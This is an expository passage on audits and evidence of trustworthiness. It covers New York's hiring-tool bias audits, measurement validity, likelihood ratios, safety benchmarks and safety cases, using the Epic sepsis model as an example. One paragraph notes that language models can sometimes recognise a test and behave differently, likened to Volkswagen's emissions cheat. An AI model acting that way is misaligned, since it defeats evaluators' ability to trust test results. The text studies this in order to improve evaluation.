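However, few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose half the applicants are women, and the recruiter with 400 applications looks only at the top twenty. If 100 men and 100 women score above the median, the published audit would report a ratio of 1.00 for women, meaning perfect equality. But if the top twenty consists of 16 men and 4 women, the recruiter looks at 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Auditing the Audits* and recommend that auditors report disparities at every point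 in the range of scores, along with the cut-offs that employers use.

A second problem is that an auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for quite different jobs. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. The first company's ratio for women is 0.60. In the pooled data, 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, so the ratio is 1.00. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study in which tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

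### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students acted like determined job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers to search its website and its pages on two job sites. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool, including those that employers supplied when the researchers wrote to them. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

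The study cannot establish how many of the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its software is exempt. It might also be unaware of the law, waiting for an auditor, or withholding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation the researchers named "null compliance." When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

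The published audits looked good. Of 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports, nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The audited tools may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that in their experience many tools on the market, possibly most, fell short of that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

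A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a suit can cost an employer far more than the fines for publishing nothing, which the researchers calculate at no more than $547,500 a year. The employers with the worst results therefore have the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't cover them.

### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching for audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for each combination of tool and type of position as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report, but the law may well not cover much of that software, so the missing audits don't necessarily mean that companies broke the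 law.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the nine ratios in 386, because it counts whole audits. A full audit has more than twenty ratios, and one low ratio is enough for it to be counted. Each group is also compared with whichever group did best, and a small group may do best by luck. The figure therefore doesn't show that half the tools are biased. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

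Missing data were a bigger obstacle. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to guess. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several audits the applicants without it far outnumbered those with it.

Gerchick and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group. Suppose 200 more people had applied in the first example without giving their sex. If all were women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 120/1,000 = 0.12, and their ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. If all were women whom it advanced, the rate would be 320/1,000 = 0.32 and the ratio would rise to 1.60. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants resemble the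 known ones in their mix of groups, the share was 28%. Both figures show how weakly the published ratios support a claim that a tool is fair, though neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

Some of the data had no connection with hiring. An employer without enough records of its own may rely on an audit that uses "test data", and the city set no requirements for such data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group, so the tool will look fair in such an audit however it treats real applicants.

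Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because its denominator is the selection rate of the most-selected group, yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these arose because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. Even a one-line formula left room for interpretation, although people often prefer checklists because two assessors should get the same answer from them.

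Readers could easily miss all this. One auditor passed tools even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one. A vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". As with the equal-opportunity offices that Edelman studied, people took the existence of the procedure as evidence of fairness.

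### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. State auditors tested this by calling the city's public helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits under the law and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

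The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, none of which a tribunal has confirmed. Timko and Schmidt explain that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. All were in public documents that the department had already examined, so the count excludes companies that published no audit. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise to help.

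The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the state's auditors had found. It also declined to research why it received so few complaints. The reason is that applicants seldom complain about software when they don't know it has rejected them.

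The city has become more assertive in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and now has more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how such tools affect employees.

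Since January, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, which addresses the outcome directly (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). At the federal level, however, Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the part of civil rights law that covers practices that look neutral but exclude some groups more than others. New York's law relies on other laws to act on a bad ratio, so its figures will matter less if those laws grow weaker.

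### What a broader audit would have cured

At least four things went wrong in New York, and an audit that relied more on judgement would have helped with only some of them.

Substantive assessment would have helped most with the narrow metric. An auditor with a wider brief could check whether high scorers do the job well, use the employer's actual cut-off, and look at disability and age, which the required calculation leaves out. The auditor could also fail a tool that picks people at random. The law allowed all this, because the city's rules set only a minimum. But nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the required groups, presumably because clients had no reason to pay for more.

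Poor data are harder to fix. A competent auditor would refuse to certify a tool on randomly generated scores and would say when too many applicants' details were missing. That would stop some misleading reports, but the auditor still wouldn't know the race of applicants who hadn't disclosed it. An auditor could partly get around this by giving the software pairs of fictitious résumés that differ only in the name, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers. This test doesn't need applicants to disclose anything, but it can miss bias that works through other details, such as gaps in employment.

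A broader audit would do nothing about employers' discretion over coverage, because nobody audits a tool that an employer has declared exempt. It might even make the problem worse. A more thorough audit costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing, which gives employers a stronger motive to decide that their recruiters, rather than the software, control hiring decisions.

Enforcement would also remain weak. The department's staff found one problem where the state's auditors found 17, even though the rules prescribed what the documents had to contain. They would presumably struggle more to judge an expert's opinion on whether a personality test suits a sales job. Tighter rules and more careful reading might have achieved more here than giving auditors greater freedom.

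*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) proposes a compromise called a criterion audit, modeled on financial auditing, and uses Local Law 144 as its example. The company documents its own testing and makes specific claims about it. An independent auditor then checks the evidence against criteria fixed in advance and gives an opinion. The criteria can go beyond the ratios and cover, for instance, whether the company has assessed the risks of bias and put someone in charge of them. Readers would get a conclusion along with the figures, and two auditors would have a common basis for reaching it. But a criterion such as "has assessed the risks" can turn into another box to tick, so the audit's value depends heavily on how closely the auditor examines the assessment itself.

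### The case for a narrow duty

Despite these faults, the law made companies publish figures they had previously kept private. These disclosures allowed Gerchick and colleagues to expose the random test data and the impossible ratios, and the researchers have released all 116 audits as an open dataset. A vaguer duty to ensure that hiring software is "fair" might have produced 116 reassuring statements that nobody could check. The law also changed some behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, although nobody knows whether its applicants fared better with human recruiters.

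The narrow duty would work better if employers had less choice over publication. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every audit on a public website. Employers could then no longer quietly replace old reports, and officials could work from a list instead of waiting for complaints. Employers would still decide whether the law covered their software, unless the city also widened the definition or required those claiming an exemption to explain why.

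## When is a test result good evidence of trustworthiness?

New York's auditors could calculate an impact ratio to two decimal places without learning whether the software was good at choosing employees. Measurement theory deals with this gap between a number and what people take it to mean. Psychologists and other social scientists developed it to study qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. Fairness and safety can't be observed directly either, so an assessor has to define the quality, choose something observable that should go with it (an indicator), and justify the link between the two.

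### From a quality to a number

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) works through the steps for assessing a chatbot that might demean people. "Demeaning" can mean many things, so the assessor first decides which groups to consider and which patterns of language count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The assessor then decides who will count these patterns and what instructions they will follow. After that, the assessor collects a sample of the chatbot's output, counts the patterns, and checks whether the counts measure what they are meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues criticize AI researchers for often jumping from a vague idea straight to a test. For example, two popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for stereotyping left paid annotators to decide what a stereotype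 was.

A test can do a lot of harm if its indicator is poorly linked to the quality it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted who would cost the most. It may have predicted costs very well, but Black patients tended to have worse access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

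The term "construct validity" comes from psychology, where a construct is a quality that people assume test scores reflect. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a questionnaire whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. To find out, a researcher could check whether high scorers also seem tense to their friends, and whether scores are unrelated to career plans, which ambition should affect. No single result is conclusive, but together they can make one interpretation much more plausible than the other.

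Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A company that calls its benchmark "validated" therefore still has to say which interpretation of the scores it has validated. Messick warns that a test can be too narrow and miss part of the quality it is meant to measure, or pick up something irrelevant, as when a mathematics exam with long-winded questions penalises poor readers. AI benchmarks have this second problem when they require a strict answer format, because a model can give the correct answer and still be marked wrong for its formatting.

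### Reliability and the kinds of validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when the thing measured hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose score from a statistical model rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Teachers rarely improve that much in a year. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on the use of language models as judges, links unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. Repeating a measurement and averaging the results reduces random error but not systematic error. For example, a hospital could check its patients' costs repeatedly and still not know their needs. Chatbots often answer the same question differently each time, so the result of a test that asks each question once depends partly on chance.

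An indicator has content validity if it covers the whole quality it is meant to measure and nothing else. COMPAS, the program that scores criminal defendants, counts someone as a reoffender if the police arrest them again within two years. This measure misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

A new measure should also agree with sound existing measures of the same quality (convergent validity). One teacher got a low score from a statistical model despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents, which is a good reason to doubt the model. But agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is sound. COMPAS would probably agree with any program that relied on arrests, because both would have the same flaw.

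Discriminant validity requires that a test's scores not track things the test isn't meant to measure. Many safety tests use a second language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites research in which opening an answer with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, so such a judge partly measures politeness.

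An assessor checks predictive validity by testing whether scores predict related facts that were not used to calculate them. Researchers compared the care software's predictions with patients' actual health and found that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally ill.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. School districts used teachers' scores to decide whom to keep, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test. Messick treats such consequences as part of validity, but he distinguishes harm caused by faulty measurement from harm caused by accurate measurement, which he considers a problem for social policy. If Poland's forecasts about single mothers were accurate, giving those mothers less help was a policy problem. Other theorists define validity more narrowly. The psychologist Denny Borsboom considers a test valid if the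 quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause differences in scores. An assessor has to examine consequences under either definition, but under Borsboom's this is separate from assessing validity.

None of this certifies a test as valid. Jacobs and Wallach argue that construct validity is a matter of degree and "is not a yes/no box to be checked."

### How far a result should change one's mind

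Suppose an assessor thinks a system is as likely to be trustworthy as not. The system then passes a test that 90% of trustworthy systems and 60% of untrustworthy ones pass. If 100 trustworthy and 100 untrustworthy systems took the test, 90 of the trustworthy ones and 60 of the untrustworthy ones would pass. So 90 of the 150 that pass are trustworthy, and the assessor's estimate of the probability that this system is trustworthy should rise from 50% to 60%.

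The likelihood ratio captures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, in this example 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. To update a belief, one states it as odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. After the test the odds are 1.5 to 1, which is 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

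Now suppose the evidence is a document, such as a risk policy, that 99% of trustworthy developers can produce and 95% of untrustworthy ones can too. The ratio is 0.99/0.95 = 1.04, and belief rises to 51%.

| Result | Probability if trustworthy | Probability if untrustworthy | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes the test | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
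| Fails the test | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Has the document | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Lacks the document | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 17% |

This is why box-ticking is weak evidence. The document may be accurate and well written, but a developer who deserves no trust can produce it almost as easily as one who does. The last row shows that a missing document is slightly stronger evidence against a developer than a failed test, but only 3% of these developers lack one. A checklist can therefore catch the few careless developers, but it provides very little evidence about the rest.

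Collecting more documents doesn't help much. Ten documents, each with a ratio of 1.04, would together provide about as much evidence as the one mediocre test, and only if they were independent. They seldom are, because a company that buys one template usually buys the whole set. The ratio also falls once a certificate brings rewards, as Goodhart's law predicts. If the allegations against Delve are true, its reports had a ratio of about 1, because any customer could get a report.

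Safety tests can have this problem too. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public suite of safety benchmarks. The models HELM Safety covers handled these requests safely 92% to 94% of the time. A safe answer to such a request is much less informative than an unsafe one. If half the models were trustworthy and 93% handled a request safely, a safe answer could raise the probability that a model is trustworthy from 50% to 54% at most (0.50/0.93).

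The starting belief matters as well. If only one system in ten on the market is trustworthy, passing the test with a ratio of 1.5 raises belief to just 14%. And in practice nobody hands the assessor these percentages. The best way to estimate them is to try the test on systems already known to be good or bad, which is validity research. Where that is impossible, it still helps to ask how easily an untrustworthy system could have got the same result. (Writers of assurance cases use related formulas called confirmation measures.)

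Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system, with the same 94% accuracy. One introduced it by a randomised rollout, so it can compare results with the old way of working. It also records when clinicians overrule the system and watches for drift. The other has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah argue that only the first hospital can confidently defend its decision to use the system. The likelihood ratio helps explain why, since a program that always answered "clear" would also be 94% accurate if 94% of the scans were clear. Srivastava and Sah also want organisations to decide in advance how confident they need to be, and to require more confidence where people could get hurt.

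### What a clean run of tests supports

Safety claims often rest on the absence of failures. If a system's true failure rate were 1%, its chance of passing 300 independent trials without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make that even less likely. If a system does pass all 300, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, after *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. One failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

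Under this rule, an assessor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A failure rate of 1% might be acceptable for a program that suggests film titles, but at that rate a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

The rule fails for three reasons, and the most common is a change of setting. The trials have to resemble the situations the system will face, but test questions rarely match what users ask. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how often users make them. An older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 98% of harmful requests about self-harm in one benchmark and 85% of those about sexual content. By this formula and the paper's estimates of how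 common these requests are, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The estimate is rough, since users' requests may be milder or more extreme than the benchmark's.

The product around the model can change too. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined 16 benchmarks of how well models follow human intentions and values. None covered whether users get help checking the model's output, which would matter to a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch mistakes.

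Trials can also depend on each other. If a tester writes ten questions and rewords each one 30 times, a system that handles one version will probably handle the rest. In the worst case, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as ten, and the tester can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

The third problem is a system that behaves differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Language models can also sometimes recognise a test, for instance from an artificial scenario. More trials of the same kind won't help, because an untrustworthy system that spots the test will pass as often as a trustworthy one, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. The assessor needs trials that the system cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or records of ordinary use.

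Someone also has to notice the failures. A judge that misses half of them doubles the limit, from 1% to 2%.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

Most published evidence about language models comes from benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences. Most of the articles (78%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores two points higher is better or scored higher by chance. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same article, and they cover only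 articles from 2024 or earlier.

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% tested only for known risks, and 79% relied mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, so in most of them a rude joke and instructions for making a bomb could count the same.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell show how much a model's safety score depends on the scoring method. They took five safety benchmarks, separated each one's questions from its scoring method, and ran every combination on 13 openly available models. Each model answered each question once, and all five methods scored the same answers. One benchmark's own method rated 97% of the answers to its questions unsafe, while another method rated about 12% of them unsafe. Changing the scoring method generally affected the results more than changing the questions did, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell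 call this finding suggestive because they tested so few models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across combinations, but one model adapted for finance ranged over nine places out of 13.

They also tested convergent and discriminant validity together. If "privacy" means the same thing in different benchmarks, two benchmarks' rankings of models on privacy should agree more than one benchmark's rankings on privacy and another harm, such as fraud. Only four of the ten categories of harm met this standard, all narrowly. For fraud, the average correlation was 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 between fraud and other harms within a benchmark. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.) For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, so a model's privacy score mostly reflected the choice of benchmark. The models were small, and the leading commercial systems might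 show a different pattern. Still, laws such as the EU AI Act require developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them but don't specify what counts as valid evidence. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that this lets developers choose the questions and the scoring.

Even a single benchmark may measure several things. HarmBench tests whether AI models refuse harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues analysed how 81 AI models did on 398 of its items, and found that statistical models with several underlying qualities predicted held-back answers clearly better than one with a single general tendency to refuse. A version with three qualities did nearly as well as the best. The three were refusal of direct requests, of requests embedded in a longer scenario, and of requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI models with the same HarmBench score can therefore have quite different weaknesses.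 The score may still be useful as a rough ranking, but it doesn't support the claim that one AI model is better at refusing in general.

### Errors in the audits of benchmarks

Researchers can check a benchmark by editing its questions. A trivial edit, such as relabelling the answers, should not change the scores, but an edit to the substance should. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran such checks on five safety benchmarks with two small language models. They also recorded everything that went wrong in their own work and sorted the mistakes into five types.

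| Failure | What happened | Why it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits that change nothing | On two benchmarks, new answer labels never reached the text that the scoring program used | Unchanged scores look like stability |
| Faulty reading of answers | The program could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | The score partly measures the program |
| Wrong scoring | A program treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant the model nearly always preferred the stereotype |
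| Wrong margins of error | The analysis treated original and edited questions as unrelated, although they come in pairs | Results look more or less certain than they are |
| Wrong reading of the result | One model gave the same answers when the people in the questions changed group | This could mean a fair model or a useless test |

None of these mistakes would have been visible in the published figures. Another scoring error arose while the researchers were fixing an earlier fault, and they caught it only by inspecting the raw output.

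Li and colleagues then assessed the ten pairs of model and benchmark against six checks. Three pairs were unsuitable for the method, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, two failed numerical checks, and two counted as exploratory. No pair could have qualified as confirmed, because they had not yet put two of the six checks into practice, so the lack of confirmed pairs is not evidence about the benchmarks. The study is small and doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that validity checks themselves need checking. Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of the errors they find along with their results.

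*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader form of disclosure. An audit card would record who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. It would also give the auditors' justifications, assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how auditors were selected and paid.

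These details affect how strong the evidence from a pass is. Suppose a company commissions three independent tests, each as good as the one in the earlier example, and publishes only a pass. A trustworthy system will pass at least one of them 99.9% of the time and an untrustworthy one 93.6% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.07, and a reader who sees only one genuine pass can't tell. An audit card that listed all the tests would reveal this, but a complete card doesn't make the audit good. In the scoring scheme, a report gets full marks for the item on outside review even if it says there was none, as long as it explains why. If a buyer checks only that a card exists, the card is weak evidence of trustworthiness, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

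### Whose definition of fairness?

One objection is that fairness has no single correct measure, so no test of it can be valid. The dispute over COMPAS is the standard example. ProPublica's journalists objected that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

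Two conflicting findings about whether a program predicts reoffending fairly can both be right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. The program labels 50 people high-risk in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. The label is right 80% of the time in each group. But 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not have reoffended get the label, or 20%, compared with 4 of 80 in the second, or 5%. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make the label equally reliable for both groups and also equalise the rates of error, and more data won't settle which matters more.

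Jacobs and Wallach accept that fairness is contested, but argue that validity work makes the disagreement explicit. The two sides appeared to be arguing about formulas when they disagreed about values, and the people with most at stake could hardly follow. If an assessor must first write down a definition in plain words, those people can dispute it without knowing any statistics. In the chatbot example, Wallach and colleagues suggest that disabled people might object that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational".

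The reply is good, but it has limits. Someone still has to choose the definition of fairness, and a company that states its choice openly may have picked the one its product satisfies most easily. Some measures are also worse than others, even though people disagree about what fairness is. For example, the New York auditor who ran a bias audit on randomly generated scores did not measure fairness under any definition.

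## How does a structured argument for safety work?

A valid test rarely settles whether a system is safe to use. An accurate warning tool doesn't help if nurses ignore its alerts, and a result from one hospital may not hold at another. In several dangerous industries, engineers write an assurance case, which explains how all the evidence fits together. They call it a safety case when it concerns safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that a list of good practices the developer followed isn't a safety case, because the developer has to explain why the evidence is enough.

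### From rules to arguments

Early safety laws required specific precautions. In 1862, 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery in England after a broken beam blocked the only shaft, and Britain then required at least two ways out of every seam. A rule like this is easy to check, but lawmakers usually learn they need it from an accident, and it doesn't help with the hazards of a new kind of industrial plant.

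According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. The regulator set goals, and the operators, who knew their plants best, had to show how they met them. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended this approach for industry in general. Offshore oil kept an older permit system until an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988 and the public inquiry recommended safety cases. Reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade, though the disaster presumably changed the industry in other ways too.

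The first safety cases were long narratives. In the late 1970s, British engineers considering an American reactor design found no good way to fit its computerised shutdown system into the narrative. They began to require an explicit argument for how the evidence showed that the plant met its goals. Even then, reviewers often had to annotate pages of prose to find the argument, so in the 1990s engineers started drawing it as a diagram.

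Civil aviation changed less. The most critical airborne software must meet all 71 objectives in the industry's guidelines, one of which is that tests cover all the high-level requirements. The guidelines don't explain why software that meets the objectives is safe. Since 2011 they have mentioned an assurance case as one way for a developer to justify using a different method.

### Toulmin's model and the two notations

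The diagrams draw on the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) how people justify claims outside mathematics. In his best-known example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject on the grounds that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant, which connects the grounds to the claim, is the general rule that people born in Bermuda are usually British subjects. If anyone questions the rule, the speaker can cite the nationality laws as backing. A possible rebuttal is that both of Harry's parents were foreigners, in which case the rule wouldn't apply.

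People usually state the grounds and leave the warrant unspoken. A vendor who says "our tool is safe because it scored 94% in trials" has given a claim and grounds, but the buyer has to supply the warrant, perhaps without noticing.

Engineers mostly use two notations. The London consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which is the more common of the two according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). In both, the main claim stands at the top of a tree, smaller claims branch out below it, and every branch should end in evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, show how the parts correspond to Toulmin's:

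| Toulmin | CAE | GSN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Claim | Goal |
| Grounds | Evidence | Solution |
| Warrant and backing | Argument | Strategy, with an optional justification |

GSN also has symbols for assumptions and for context, such as where the system will operate. The bigger difference is that GSN lets an author omit the warrant between a goal and its sub-goals when the reasoning seems obvious, while CAE expects an argument at every step. Omitting the warrant makes the diagram tidier, but two readers may then supply different warrants and believe they agree. Neither notation originally had a symbol for Toulmin's rebuttal, although later extensions let reviewers attach objections.

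### An argument for a sepsis warning tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Many hospitals therefore use software that scores patients from their records and alerts staff when a score is high.

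Suppose a hospital wants to introduce such a tool. The top claim in its safety argument is that adult patients on its general wards will be safer with the tool than without it. The argument also has to specify the setting. It covers one version of the software and excludes intensive care and children. Alerts go to the patient's nurse, and nurses continue their routine checks. If the hospital changes any of this, it has to review the argument.

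The tool helps if it warns of sepsis early and staff act on the warning. It could do harm if staff became less watchful or if false alarms distracted them. The hospital therefore needs four sub-claims, each with evidence and a warrant:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Warrant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool flags most patients with sepsis early enough to help | The vendor's study at three other hospitals | A tool that is accurate there will be accurate here |
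| Staff respond to alerts in time | Response times from a six-week trial on two wards | Staff will respond as quickly in normal use as in the trial |
| Staff still notice patients whom the tool misses | Records of routine checks before and during the trial | Nurses who check patients as often and as carefully as before will notice as much as before |
| False alarms do less harm than early warnings do good | Counts of alerts and of antibiotic prescriptions in the trial | The main costs are wasted time and unneeded antibiotics, which the trial measured |

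The step from these sub-claims to the top claim also needs a warrant, namely that a tool which brings a real benefit and little harm makes patients safer. This holds only if the hospital hasn't overlooked another serious harm. As evidence that it hasn't, the hospital could provide a record of a workshop where nurses, doctors and engineers went through everything that might go wrong.

A reviewer can now object to a particular step. The most obvious objection is to the first warrant, because the vendor measured the tool's accuracy at other hospitals, and even if its study was flawless, the figures may not apply here. This objection is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. A reviewer could also question the second warrant, since staff may respond faster when they know someone is timing them.

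### What happened with the Epic model

The objection about other hospitals was serious for Epic's sepsis model because many hospitals use the American company's record-keeping software. Epic had reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

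In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. About 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 181 of every 1,000, but only 22 of those involved sepsis, and it missed the other 44 sepsis cases.

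Figures like these would undermine two branches of the hospital's argument. The tool would be missing most patients with sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 159 false alarms to get 22 correct ones. An assessor with a checklist could have asked whether anyone had validated the model and been told that someone had.

One hospital's result doesn't show how the tool performs elsewhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest was slightly worse than guessing, and the highest matched the top of Epic's range. Epic's figures might have been accurate for a given hospital, but the hospital could only have known by checking the tool on its own patients.

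In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trains on each hospital's data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems. Local training seems to have resolved much of the objection. But performance still varied a lot between institutions, and the study advises hospitals to run their own tests. Most alerts were also still false, so the sub-claim about false alarms would still need work.

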